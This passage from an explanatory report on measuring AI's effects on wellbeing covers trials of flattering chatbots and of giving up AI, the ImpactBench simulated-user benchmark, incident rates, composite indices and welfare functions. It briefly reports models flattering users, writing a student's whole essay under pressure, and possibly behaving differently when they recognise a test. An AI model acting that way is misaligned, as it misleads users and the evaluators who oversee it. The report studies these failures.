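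The 0.19-point gap is an effect of flattery. It does not show whether talking to a neutral chatbot is better or worse than talking to none, because the main results compare the chatbots with one another, and the group without AI answered surveys only at the start and end. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, where flattery could be especially harmful. Even so, they found no difference in mood between users of the three chatbots. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering one. A company that gave users the style they preferred would often give them the one that left people less satisfied with their friends.

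*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial, in which 183 people were assigned to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect of the companion on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. With so few people, though, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, twice the size of the flattery effect.

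The most direct evidence on ordinary AI use comes from an experiment in which people stopped using it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users in mid-2026, most of whom used it mainly to get things done. They randomly assigned 306 to stay off AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked whether people had used ChatGPT on other devices.

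Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which stayed off AI for longer. This is a small effect, enough to move a typical person past about four in every hundred peers. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also reported more social support and more in-person contact, with no measurable change in working time. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or wider psychological wellbeing.

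Participants' comments suggest how a tool for work could affect loneliness. Some asked relatives for recipes, or thought through ideas with colleagues, when they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Only 7.7% of the comments from the two-week group explicitly mentioned turning to people instead, but such small exchanges can help people feel that they belong.

The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for one day or two weeks, and some may have made a special effort to see people. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the result was similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Everyone who took part had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, or roughly $170 a month. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues fitted a curve to their own survey, and on that curve about a quarter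 of users would refuse that amount. The trial therefore excluded the kind of users who account for nearly nine-tenths of the consumer surplus in the survey.

The tutoring trials described earlier measured test scores. Soh and colleagues measured a less obvious outcome, commitment to career plans, in an experiment that *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses. They ran it first with college and university students and then with a larger national sample. Over four days, some participants reflected on their careers in conversation with an AI agent, while others completed the same activities in an online journal. The AI group ended up less committed to their career plans. A lower commitment score could mean that a student has abandoned a plan that never suited her, which is probably a benefit, or that she has only become unsure of herself, which is not. Researchers would have to find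 out why the students had changed their minds.

### When asking prices and wellbeing disagree

Everyone in the ChatGPT trial wanted payment to stop using AI, yet those who stopped for longer became less lonely. An earlier experiment on Facebook showed a clearer conflict of the same kind. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned some users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, and they reported greater wellbeing than those who stayed.

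Participants' willingness to accept (WTA), the payment they required to give up Facebook, implies that Facebook benefited them, but their reported wellbeing implies that it harmed them. They may have misjudged how leaving would feel, perhaps because using Facebook had become a habit. After four weeks away, people placed a lower value on Facebook and went on using it less, which supports this explanation. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual methods may therefore overstate consumer surplus.

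People may also want things that don't make them feel better. The users who left Facebook knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. A desire theorist could count the lost knowledge as a harm to someone who wanted to be well informed, even if she was happier without it, whereas a hedonist would give more weight to how she felt. HM Treasury does not expect the two kinds of valuation to match unless people make choices solely to maximize their own reported wellbeing.

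The product market trap is a less convincing explanation. It would explain why people demanded money to leave Facebook while their friends stayed, but then those who left should have felt worse, and on average they felt better.

The conflict between the two measures is so far much weaker for AI. In one trial, giving up AI reduced people's loneliness but had no clear effect on their mood or wider wellbeing.

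### What trials leave out

Most of these experiments lasted a month or less. A student may need years to discover that she never learned to write, and a worker may not notice that he has lost a skill until the software fails. Time seems to matter in the ChatGPT trial, where loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts longer, and differences in how competent and autonomous people felt appeared only at the follow-up. Ruan and colleagues add that someone who talks to people less may become worse at forming relationships well before she reports feeling lonely.

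Trials usually measure effects only on the people who take part. If a man spends his evenings with a chatbot, researchers may survey him but not his wife.

Effects on whole institutions are harder still to measure, because they reach the comparison group too. Suppose AI directly raises each user's life satisfaction by 0.1 points, but also makes schools and workplaces worse in ways that lower everyone's by 0.3. Compared with a world without AI, users are 0.2 points worse off and non-users 0.3 points worse off. A trial comparing the two groups would still find a benefit of 0.1 points, because the 0.3-point loss affects both. Researchers could detect some local effects by randomizing whole schools or towns, but not changes to a national job market or to politics.

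Small trials also miss rare, serious harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 300 users would most likely not include anyone who was harmed. If a billion people used the chatbot, 100,000 of them would be seriously harmed at the same rate.

Finally, AI products change while researchers study them. The nutrition chatbot in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial held in 2024, temporarily lost access to participants' meal records, and the researchers had to retrain its counselling model. Removing such faults from the results would be misleading, because they are part of using real software, but they make it difficult to say which version of a product a trial tested. Fang and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both used GPT-4o, which several newer models have since surpassed.

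### Scoring the model in place of the person

Because trials are slow, many researchers measure how a model behaves instead of what happens to its users. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. The Flourishing AI Benchmark (2025) covers seven dimensions, which are VanderWeele's six domains plus faith. It uses both objective questions and open-ended ones that researchers score against a rubric. The overall score depends partly on whether it is an ordinary average or a geometric mean, which falls sharply if the model does badly on any one dimension.

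The benchmark tests a model's reply to a single message, but some harms develop over a conversation. A chatbot might give sensible advice, then tell the user what she wants to hear once she objects. Newer benchmarks tend to focus on particular risks. For instance, KORA covers risks to children, and HumaneBench tests whether chatbots still respect users' wellbeing when instructed to disregard it.

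*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines material from 26 benchmarks, including all three of these, into 809 metrics. Each metric describes one behaviour that a judge could find in a conversation. 460 describe helpful behaviours, such as encouraging a user to think through her own reasons, and 349 describe harmful ones, such as discouraging her from seeing friends.

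For each metric, an AI model wrote three scenarios, and the researchers used a teenage and an adult version of each. A second model played the user and talked for up to six turns with the model under test. A third model then judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten models on all 809 metrics produced 48,540 conversations (809 × 3 × 2 × 10).

In one simulated conversation, a student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but when the student pressed, it wrote the whole essay. The only request it later refused was to invent citations. A test of the first reply alone would have missed both the essay and the refusal.

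Across all the conversations, the models showed the helpful behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful one 53.1% of the time. They did best on privacy and security and worst on learning and skills, where they passed 45.9% of tests for helpful behaviour and 16.3% of tests for avoiding harm.

These percentages don't measure how often AI helps or harms people in ordinary use, because the simulated user had instructions to draw out a failure. Expert reviewers judged that 71% of the conversations they sampled put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The gap between 68.7% and 53.1% doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder for models than helping, since the two sets of metrics test different behaviours. Each test also counts only as a pass or fail, however serious the behaviour.

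To check the AI judge, the researchers had 19 outside experts review conversations for 18 of the 809 metrics. The judge matched the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.667. But on four metrics that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, and they agreed least about whether a model was helping someone learn step by step. The majority verdict is therefore a weak standard for some of the most important questions.

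The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten models tested, as was Claude Sonnet 5, which played the user. A model might give higher scores to answers in its own style. The judge's agreement with the experts is some reassurance, but the sample was too small to rule out this bias for every metric.

The rankings also depended on how the researchers weighted the results. They first counted every conversation equally, which gave more influence to benchmarks with more metrics. Just two of the 26 sources, KORA and a Stanford list of chatbot harms, supplied over half of the metrics for harmful behaviour. The researchers then gave each benchmark equal weight. These were the top four models at avoiding harm:

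| Model | Every conversation counts equally | Every benchmark counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |

The changes were modest. The same model came last either way, and the order for helpful behaviour did not change. A buyer could reasonably trust the difference between a model near the top and one near the bottom, but not between second and fourth place.

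MIT Media Lab's public website, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, presents the scores as an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. The letters make the scores easier to read but can exaggerate small differences. In one published comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna received a B− for an overall score of 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+ for 0.69. The label's separate grades for different behaviours are more useful. For example, neither model earned better than a D− on promoting learning.

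Simulation results matter for human welfare only if a model's good behaviour in a simulation predicts good outcomes in people's lives. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they measured proxies, and that a model which passes a test of supporting agency may not make its users any more autonomous. Test results and real outcomes do seem to be connected for flattery, since benchmarks penalise it and Ibrahim and colleagues found that it made people less satisfied with their social lives.

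The ChatGPT trial suggests how the connection could fail. If people became lonelier because they stopped asking colleagues for help, this could happen even if the chatbot answered every question perfectly, and a judge reading the transcripts would find nothing wrong. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and the versions the researchers tested lacked some of the instructions and safeguards of finished products.

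A better check would be to randomly assign people to high-scoring or low-scoring models and see whether their lives differed as the scores predicted. The best and worst models on ImpactBench were 38.6 points apart on avoiding harm, which should be enough for such a trial to detect a difference if the scores reflect real effects. Without that evidence, the benchmark is more useful for finding faults that developers can fix, such as writing a student's essay for her, than for estimating how much good a model does.

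### Counting incidents

Rare and severe harms are easier to find in reports from the real world. The AI Incident Database and similar public registers collect cases in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did, many of them from news stories. A single well-documented case can alert developers to a danger that nobody had thought to test for. But the number of cases doesn't show how dangerous AI is, because a rate also needs a denominator:

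incident rate = number of harmful incidents ÷ number of occasions on which harm could have occurred

Suppose a register lists 200 chatbot incidents one year and 400 the next, while the number of conversations grows from 100 billion to 400 billion. The rate has fallen from two incidents per billion conversations to one. If conversations had grown only to 150 billion, the same counts would mean the rate had risen by a third, so the register alone can't show whether the rate is rising or falling.

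The choice of denominator can matter as much as the count. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. If emotional harm arises mainly in those messages, its rate among them is about 50 times its rate among all messages. The rate among those messages would be more useful to someone designing a companion chatbot, and the rate among all messages to someone estimating the risk to an average user.

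The count of incidents is also unreliable. Journalists may report more cases because AI has become a bigger story, and families may never learn that a relative had confided in a chatbot. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of skill, rarely produce an event to report. Even a complete count would have to be compared with what would have happened without the chatbot, since a patient who received bad medical advice from it might otherwise have received worse advice, or none. A register of incidents also leaves out benefits, such as patients who reached hospital in time because a chatbot told them to go.

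## Weighting different goods against each other

An AI system might improve people's health but make them lonelier. Judging whether it does more good than harm requires deciding how much weight to give each effect. A composite index combines several indicators into one number using a fixed rule, which sets those weights in advance.

### Building an index

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) divides building an index into ten steps, starting with a theory of what the index should measure and ending with its presentation. The arithmetic involves rescaling the indicators, weighting them, combining them and testing the result.

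Rescaling is necessary because nobody can add years of life to answers on a questionnaire. A common method puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

Suppose a health service has to choose between two AI systems for people with long-term illnesses. It has scored each system on patients' health, their autonomy (how far they run their own lives) and their social connection. System X scores 90, 40 and 50, and system Y scores 60, 60 and 58. The simplest index is a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1:

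index = (health weight × health) + (autonomy weight × autonomy) + (connection weight × connection)

With a weight of one-third on each, X wins narrowly. Other reasonable rules favour Y.

| Rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 60 | 59.3 |
| Average, with 0.2 on health and 0.4 on each of the others | 54 | 59.2 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| Average, equal weights, no score below 45 allowed | fails on autonomy | 59.3 |

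Weights set how much of one good to give up for a gain in another. Under equal weights, the health service would give up one point of health for one point of autonomy. If health's weight falls to 0.2 and autonomy's rises to 0.4, it would give up two points of health for the same gain. The weight of 0.4 therefore measures how much a point of autonomy is worth relative to a point of another good, not what share of a good life autonomy makes up.

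How much of one good makes up for a loss of another also depends on how the scores are rescaled. Suppose the service scores health as a percentage of some target, and a committee raises the target by 10%. X's health score drops from 90 to about 82 and Y's from 60 to about 55. Y now has the higher overall score, 57.5 to 57.3, although the weights and the patients' health haven't changed.

A geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product. It penalizes unevenness because the rate of exchange between goods changes with the scores. For X, which is strong on health and weak on autonomy, one extra point of autonomy is worth 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25 points of health. For Y, the rate is one to one. This fits the view that good health can't fully make up for having no say in one's own life. The Flourishing AI Benchmark uses a geometric mean for a similar reason. The drawback is that the rates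 become extreme when a score is close to zero.

Sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions to see whether the result changes. If autonomy and connection split the remaining weight equally, X wins on the ordinary average only when health gets more than about 32%. Equal weighting gives health 33%, so a small change in the weights could reverse the result. Across all possible combinations of weights, X wins in 47% of cases with the ordinary average and in 37% with the geometric mean. These percentages are not the probability that X is the better system. A health service with good reasons to put health first could choose X with confidence, but it would have to give those reasons.

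### Choosing the weights

The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by 14 experts whom the Secretary-General asked for measures to complement GDP, includes a short guide to where the weights should come from. It describes four main sources: statistical patterns in the data, equal weighting, deliberation by experts or the public, and people's own preferences.

Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. In scores for fifty chatbots, for example, health and autonomy might rise and fall together while social connection varies independently. Principal component analysis, a technique for finding the main pattern in a set of data, would give connection little weight because it doesn't vary with the other two, regardless of how much it matters to people. The experts warn that such methods leave the value judgement implicit. Another method on the OECD list, known as "benefit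 of the doubt", gives each candidate the weights that maximise its score. X could be scored entirely on health and Y entirely on autonomy, and both would get full marks.

Equal weights are easy to explain, but the result depends on how the designer divides up the goods. If the health service splits social connection into family and friends, and each system scores the same on both as it did on connection, Y wins by 59 to 57.5. Connection now has half the total weight, though nobody decided that it should. ImpactBench's rankings similarly depended on grouping. The usual defence of equal weighting, as Fleurbaey (2026) notes in *On dashboards and indicators*, is that weights should be equal when there is no reason to make them unequal, but the United Nations experts call the practice "essentially arbitrary".

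A panel can instead discuss what matters and divide, say, 100 points among the dimensions. This makes the value judgement explicit, and people may accept it more readily. But the outcome depends on how the organizers frame the question and whom they invite. If a panel of doctors gave half the points to health and a quarter to each of the others, X would win by 67.5 to 59.5, but if a panel of patients gave health only a fifth, Y would win.

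The remaining approach is to find out how much people value each good in their own lives. Researchers can ask people to choose between hypothetical lives, observe what they give up in practice, or estimate how strongly life satisfaction rises with health, autonomy and connection and use those estimates as weights. This lets the people who will live with the consequences decide how much each good counts. But preferences are hard to measure, and the methods may conflict, as choices and reported wellbeing did in the Facebook experiment. Satisfaction data can also mislead because a cheerful person may report both better health and a better life, which would make health look more important than it is.

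None of the four methods avoids a value judgement. Deliberation and preference studies have the advantage that critics can see whose judgement it was.

### The price of a year of life

The best-known composite index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990 to compare countries on more than income. It combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per head. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), a life expectancy of 20 scores 0 and one of 85 scores 1. Income runs from $100 to $75,000 on a logarithmic scale, on which going from $1,000 to $2,000 counts for as much as going from $10,000 to $20,000. In Benin, a life expectancy of 60.8 years gives a health score of 0.628, schooling scores 0.396, and an income of $3,806 scores 0.550. The HDI is their geometric mean:

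(0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

UNDP does not set a price on life, but its formula implies one. If life expectancy falls by a year, some rise in income will bring the index back to where it was. For small changes, that rise is:

price of a year of life = income × ln(income ÷ lowest income on the scale) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

In Benin the price comes to 3,806 × ln(38.06) ÷ 40.8, or about $340 per person, which is 9% of average income.

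The implied prices were much stranger in 2010, when UNDP first replaced the ordinary average with the geometric mean. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the new index implied a value for an extra year of life of $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents a head and shortened lives by a year would have raised its index. Zimbabwe's income was barely above the bottom of the scale, so the logarithm was close to zero, and 51 cents raised the index by as much as a year of life. The change of method lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. With an ordinary average and today's scales, a year of life would be valued at about 10% of income in any country below the $75,000 ceiling.

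Rodríguez (2010), UNDP's head of research on the index, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* that critics were misreading the HDI, which measures people's capabilities and was never meant to measure the value of a life. On this view, the huge gap between rich and poor countries shows only that extra income adds little to capabilities where people are already rich. Rodríguez defended the geometric mean because, under the old average, the importance of improving one dimension did not depend on how much of it a country already had.

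Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, pointed out that this defence is itself about trade-offs. Someone who rejects the old index because it let income replace health too easily can't also say that the index's trade-offs are irrelevant. This seems right, because a government that used the HDI to choose between policies would be accepting its trade-offs, whatever the index measures. Ravallion also showed that another formula, the Chakravarty index, could make it harder to substitute one good for another while avoiding such low valuations.

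*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that the Chakravarty formulas have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings of countries. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* finds that the rival methods rank most countries similarly. This is unsurprising, because countries where people live long also tend to have more schooling and higher incomes, and when a country ranks similarly on every indicator, the weights have little effect on its overall rank.

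AI could easily improve some indicators and worsen others, for example by raising incomes while weakening relationships. Whether an index then shows a net benefit depends on the relative weight it gives each indicator. An index that ranks countries sensibly may therefore be a poor guide to whether AI benefits them.

UNDP also ignores income above $75,000 a head when it calculates the HDI. Nine countries, including Norway and Singapore, were over that ceiling in 2023. If AI doubled their incomes and changed nothing else, their HDI would stay the same.

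### Return on Flourishing

The HDI describes a whole country. Ruan and colleagues propose an index for judging a particular AI system or policy, which they call Return on Flourishing. They regroup VanderWeele's domains and add the natural environment, to get six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Their first formula adds up the flourishing of everyone in a population of N people:

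F = ω₁F₁ + ω₂F₂ + … + ω_N F_N

F₁ is the first person's flourishing, and ω₁ (omega) fixes how much that person counts. Their second formula adds up the dimensions:

F = ω₁ physical + ω₂ emotional + ω₃ financial + ω₄ relational + ω₅ spiritual + ω₆ planetary

The return is the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent:

Return on Flourishing = (F afterwards − F before) ÷ cost

Ruan and colleagues use the same symbol, ω, for two different things. Taken literally, the weight on the first person would also be the weight on physical wellbeing. A clearer version would use *a* for the weights on people and *b* for the weights on dimensions:

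F = the sum, over every person and every dimension, of (a for that person × b for that dimension × the person's score on that dimension)

Ruan and colleagues give no values for either set of weights. They acknowledge that the weights are uncalibrated and that nobody has yet validated the framework in a field trial. The choice of weights could easily decide the result. Suppose a company spends $2 million on AI. Its employees' scores rise by 12 points on financial wellbeing and 3 on emotional wellbeing, fall by 6 on relational wellbeing and 3 on spiritual wellbeing, and stay the same on the other two dimensions. With equal weights, flourishing rises by one point, a return of half a point per million dollars. If relational wellbeing gets a third of the weight and the other five dimensions share the rest equally, flourishing falls by 0.4 points and the return is negative.

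The formula has two other problems. It compares flourishing before and after, so it counts improvements that would have happened without the AI. Ruan and colleagues require a counterfactual elsewhere in the paper, and the formula should match. Dividing by cost also favours small, cheap projects. A $1 million system that raises flourishing by two points has twice the return of a $10 million system that raises it by ten, but a government with $10 million to spend and only one use for the smaller system would do more good with the larger one.

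More ambitiously, Ruan and colleagues suggest that developers could build flourishing into what an AI system tries to maximize:

R = αΠ + βF

Π (pi) stands for profit, engagement or output, and α and β are again weights. They expect β to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant. That alone would not make flourishing dominant, because they do not say that α must shrink, and the balance also depends on the units in which developers measure Π and F. They warn that the measure is not ready to be a goal for an AI system to pursue on its own.

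### Floors

In the company example, equal weights allowed a pay rise to make up for weaker relationships. But some losses may be too serious for any gain elsewhere to offset. A floor rules out such exchanges by setting a minimum on one dimension. A floor of 45 therefore excludes system X, however much it improves patients' health.

Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* calls this approach "constrained pluralism". Analysts may add up different goods as long as each stays above an agreed floor, but they may not trade without limit between dimensions, people or generations. For instance, more convenient entertainment should not make up for the ruin of a community's basic health. Ruan also argues that if a powerful AI system pursues a slightly mistaken formula across a whole economy, small errors in the weights could do great damage, and floors would limit it.

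Ruan and colleagues therefore treat a positive return as necessary but not sufficient. They would normally approve or expand an AI project only if:

- its return is positive compared with the counterfactual
- no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold
- no group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss
- the result holds up under other weights, measures and time horizons
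- it does at least as well as any feasible alternative

They illustrate the rule with an imaginary service company that introduces AI across about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15%, errors fall by 12% and the project makes money, but employees lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. By the standards of an ordinary business case, the project would be a success. Under the rule, the company would have to redesign it, perhaps by guaranteeing employees new roles or sharing the gains through higher pay, and then test it again.

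Ruan and colleagues want the floors to be set through a transparent process that includes the people affected, so that the company deploying the AI doesn't decide alone. This is sensible, since the company has an interest in low floors. But participants may disagree just as much about floors as about weights, and the choice of participants can again determine the result. A floor also makes small differences decisive. X would have passed with an autonomy score of 46 and failed with 44, even if the questionnaire can't reliably distinguish the two scores.

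Floors can also block improvements. Suppose patients currently score 50 on health, 30 on autonomy and 45 on connection, and X is the only system on offer. X would raise all three scores, but a floor of 45 would rule it out because autonomy would reach only 40. A limit on how far any score may fall would avoid this mistake, but it would also allow X to leave patients with very little autonomy. A health service might therefore want to combine such a limit with a target that systems must move towards.

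The hardest case is when every option breaches a floor. Suppose the floors are 70 for health and 45 for autonomy, and X falls short by 5 points on autonomy and Y by 10 points on health. The service could reject both, but the patients' current situation also breaches both floors. It could rank the floors and protect health first, but then the smallest shortfall in health would outweigh the largest in autonomy. Or it could choose the less serious breach, but to decide whether 5 points of autonomy matter more than 10 points of health, it would need the kind of weight that the floors were meant to make unnecessary.

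### Leaving the indicators side by side

Another way to avoid weights is to publish a dashboard, a set of indicators shown side by side without being added up. *Counting What Counts* proposes one with 31 indicators. Five, including deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions, cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet. Fourteen describe current wellbeing, including healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction and the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day. Six measure inequality and poverty. The last six track what a society will need in future, such as natural resources and trust between people.

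The experts use AI to show why GDP isn't enough. AI may bring much faster productivity growth and, at the same time, mass unemployment and new weapons, so they write that it would be "myopic" to judge its merit by its contribution to GDP alone. They expect AI to affect every area of their framework.

The dashboard measures outcomes and deliberately leaves out the things that enable them, including technological capacity. Adopting AI would not improve a country's results unless people's lives improved in a way the indicators cover. But the dashboard would not show whether AI caused an improvement. Several indicators also currently lag by two to four years, so in December 2026 the slowest data would date from about the time of ChatGPT's launch. The experts also acknowledge that their indicator of digital skills does not fully show who gains and who is at risk from digital technology.

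They recognize that no dashboard can show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another deteriorates. They recommend developing a few headline indices to publish alongside GDP, but despite long discussions they could not agree on one. Their two illustrations are household income adjusted for inequality, and a version with further deductions when a country falls short on goods that money does not measure, such as health or clean air. Researchers have estimated how people trade income against life expectancy, but not how they trade it against some of the other goods.

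Fleurbaey, an economist who advised the group, sets out a way of making such deductions for one person. In a simple version with a single good besides income:

adjusted income = income × e^(−relative weight × shortfall)

Here e is about 2.718, and the shortfall is how far the person is below a good level of the other good. Suppose a woman earns $40,000 and her social life is 0.2 below a good level, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a relative weight of 0.5, her adjusted income is about $36,190, so she is as well off as someone who earns that much and has a good social life. An AI tool then helps her earn $42,000, but she sees less of her colleagues and the shortfall grows to 0.3. Her adjusted income is now about $36,150, so she is slightly worse off than before. With a lower weight, she would be better off than before.

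Fleurbaey argues that refusing to weight different goods only hides the weights. This answers a critic who might say that the relative weight of 0.5 is invented, and that it would be more honest to report her income and her social life separately. People who make consistent decisions from a dashboard must be ranking combinations of its indicators, and a formula can represent that ranking. If the health service looks at the separate scores and chooses X, it acts as though health had more than 32% of the weight, assuming that it averages the scores and cares equally about autonomy and connection.

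One choice reveals only a range of possible weights, and the service may have had a floor or a geometric mean in mind instead. The argument also doesn't apply to a committee whose decisions are inconsistent. But inconsistency is a poor defence of dashboards, since it means that similar groups of patients get different treatment for no good reason. A more fundamental objection is that some goods have no common scale. If so, there may be options that no set of weights could rank.

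Fleurbaey would keep dashboards because people need the separate indicators to find out why an index has fallen. He doesn't expect everyone to accept the same index, because people disagree about what makes one life better than another. He would have statisticians publish several, each based on a coherent moral view and accompanied by its own dashboard. A utilitarian index might use life satisfaction, for example, while another might measure the opportunities open to people from different backgrounds. If AI raised the first and lowered the second, better data could make both more accurate, but people would still have to argue about which matters more.

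## Weighing gains and losses across people

People who agree on how much health matters relative to autonomy can still disagree about how much one person's gain matters relative to another's loss. An AI system that helps millions of people may put others out of work. Economists have two standard tests for such cases, and several formulas to use when the tests are not enough.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

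A change passes the Pareto test if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend a slightly stronger standard for AI, under which everyone should benefit. Few people would object to a change that passes the Pareto test, but almost no technology does. A chatbot fails if even one tutor loses pupils to it, however many pupils learn more.

The test also can't settle many choices. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) describes the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. An economy's front might include one outcome where most of AI's gains go to investors and another where most go to workers, and the Pareto test gives no reason to prefer either.

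The Kaldor-Hicks test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is much easier to pass than the Pareto test. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Suppose AI adds $1,000 to the income of a consultant on $100,000 and takes $500 from a call-centre worker on $20,000. Their combined income rises by $500. The change passes because the consultant could give the worker $500 and still be better off. It fails the Pareto test unless the consultant actually pays the worker.

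Conventional cost-benefit analysis rests on the Kaldor-Hicks test. Cordes (2026) explains in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that analysts using this approach count a dollar the same no matter who receives it.

The obvious objection is that winners seldom compensate losers. The call-centre worker is no better off if the consultant could have compensated her but didn't. Defenders reply that governments should choose the projects that make the country richer and then help the losers through taxes and benefits, which is usually cheaper than rejecting good projects. They add that someone who loses from one change will probably gain from others.

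Whether this reply works for AI depends on who loses and whether the gains can be taxed. If the same people lose each time the technology improves, their losses won't even out. A government can tax the consultant's extra income, but much of what users gain from AI is consumer surplus, which isn't income and goes untaxed. And if the consultant lives in California and the call centre is in Manila, no tax system covers both of them.

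### Three social welfare functions

When some people gain and others lose, and nobody compensates the losers, an overall judgement needs a social welfare function. This is a rule that turns the wellbeing of every individual into one ranking of outcomes for society. If u₁ is the first person's wellbeing and there are N people, three well-known versions are:

- utilitarian: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N
- prioritarian: W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(u_N), where g rises more and more slowly as wellbeing rises
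- maximin: W = the lowest of u₁, u₂, …, u_N

Utilitarians add up wellbeing, not money. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar does less for a person the more she already has, and a common way to represent this is to set wellbeing equal to the natural logarithm of income. The change in the consultant's and the worker's wellbeing is then:

consultant: ln(101,000 ÷ 100,000) ≈ +0.010

worker: ln(19,500 ÷ 20,000) ≈ −0.025

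The total is about −0.015, so the change leaves the pair worse off overall even though it makes them $500 richer. The worker loses half as many dollars as the consultant gains, but her loss is 2.5% of her income, while the consultant's gain is 1%. If the government took $380 of the consultant's gain and gave it to the worker, the total would be slightly positive. A judgement about AI may therefore depend as much on the tax system as on the technology.

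Prioritarians hold that a gain in wellbeing, and not just in money, matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Suppose two AI systems, P and Q, would affect Ann and Ben, whose wellbeing can be scored from 0 to 100. Let g be the square root.

| | Ann | Ben | Utilitarian sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49 | 16 | 65 | 11 | 16 |
| System P | 64 | 4 | 68 | 10 | 4 |
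| System Q | 81 | 9 | 90 | 12 | 9 |

A utilitarian would accept either system. A prioritarian using this formula would accept Q but reject P, because Ann's gain of 15 points doesn't make up for Ben's loss of 12. Someone who follows the maximin rule would reject both, since each leaves the worse-off person with less.

Each rule has awkward consequences. Utilitarians must accept ruin for a few people if enough others gain a little. Under maximin, no benefit to Ann could justify taking even one point from Ben. If maximin were applied to the whole world, the judgement would also depend entirely on whoever is worst off, who may never have come across AI.

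Prioritarians avoid both extremes, but they need to know how well off people are as well as how much they gain or lose. Their result can also depend on where the scale starts. If we add 100 to every score in the table, the sum of square roots for P becomes slightly higher than the sum for no AI, although nobody's gain or loss has changed.

AI developers already use a rule of this kind, often without noticing. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that a model trained for the highest average accuracy in effect maximizes a utilitarian sum in which each correct prediction counts equally. Suppose one model correctly diagnoses 95% of a majority group and 60% of a minority that makes up a tenth of patients. Another correctly diagnoses 91% of the majority and 90% of the minority. The first has the higher average, 91.5% to 90.9%, so a developer who looks only at average accuracy would choose it.

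### Arrow's theorem and Sen's way out

Comparing Ann's wellbeing with Ben's is difficult, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that asking people which outcomes they prefer cannot, in general, replace such comparisons.

Suppose three people are choosing between banning a new AI system, licensing it and allowing it freely. The first ranks the options ban, license, allow; the second, license, allow, ban; and the third, allow, ban, license. Two of the three prefer a ban to licensing, two prefer licensing to free use, and two prefer free use to a ban. Each option therefore loses to another by majority vote, so majority voting cannot identify a best one.

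Arrow showed that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- it produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever people's preferences are
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society
- society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two
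- no single person's preferences always decide the outcome

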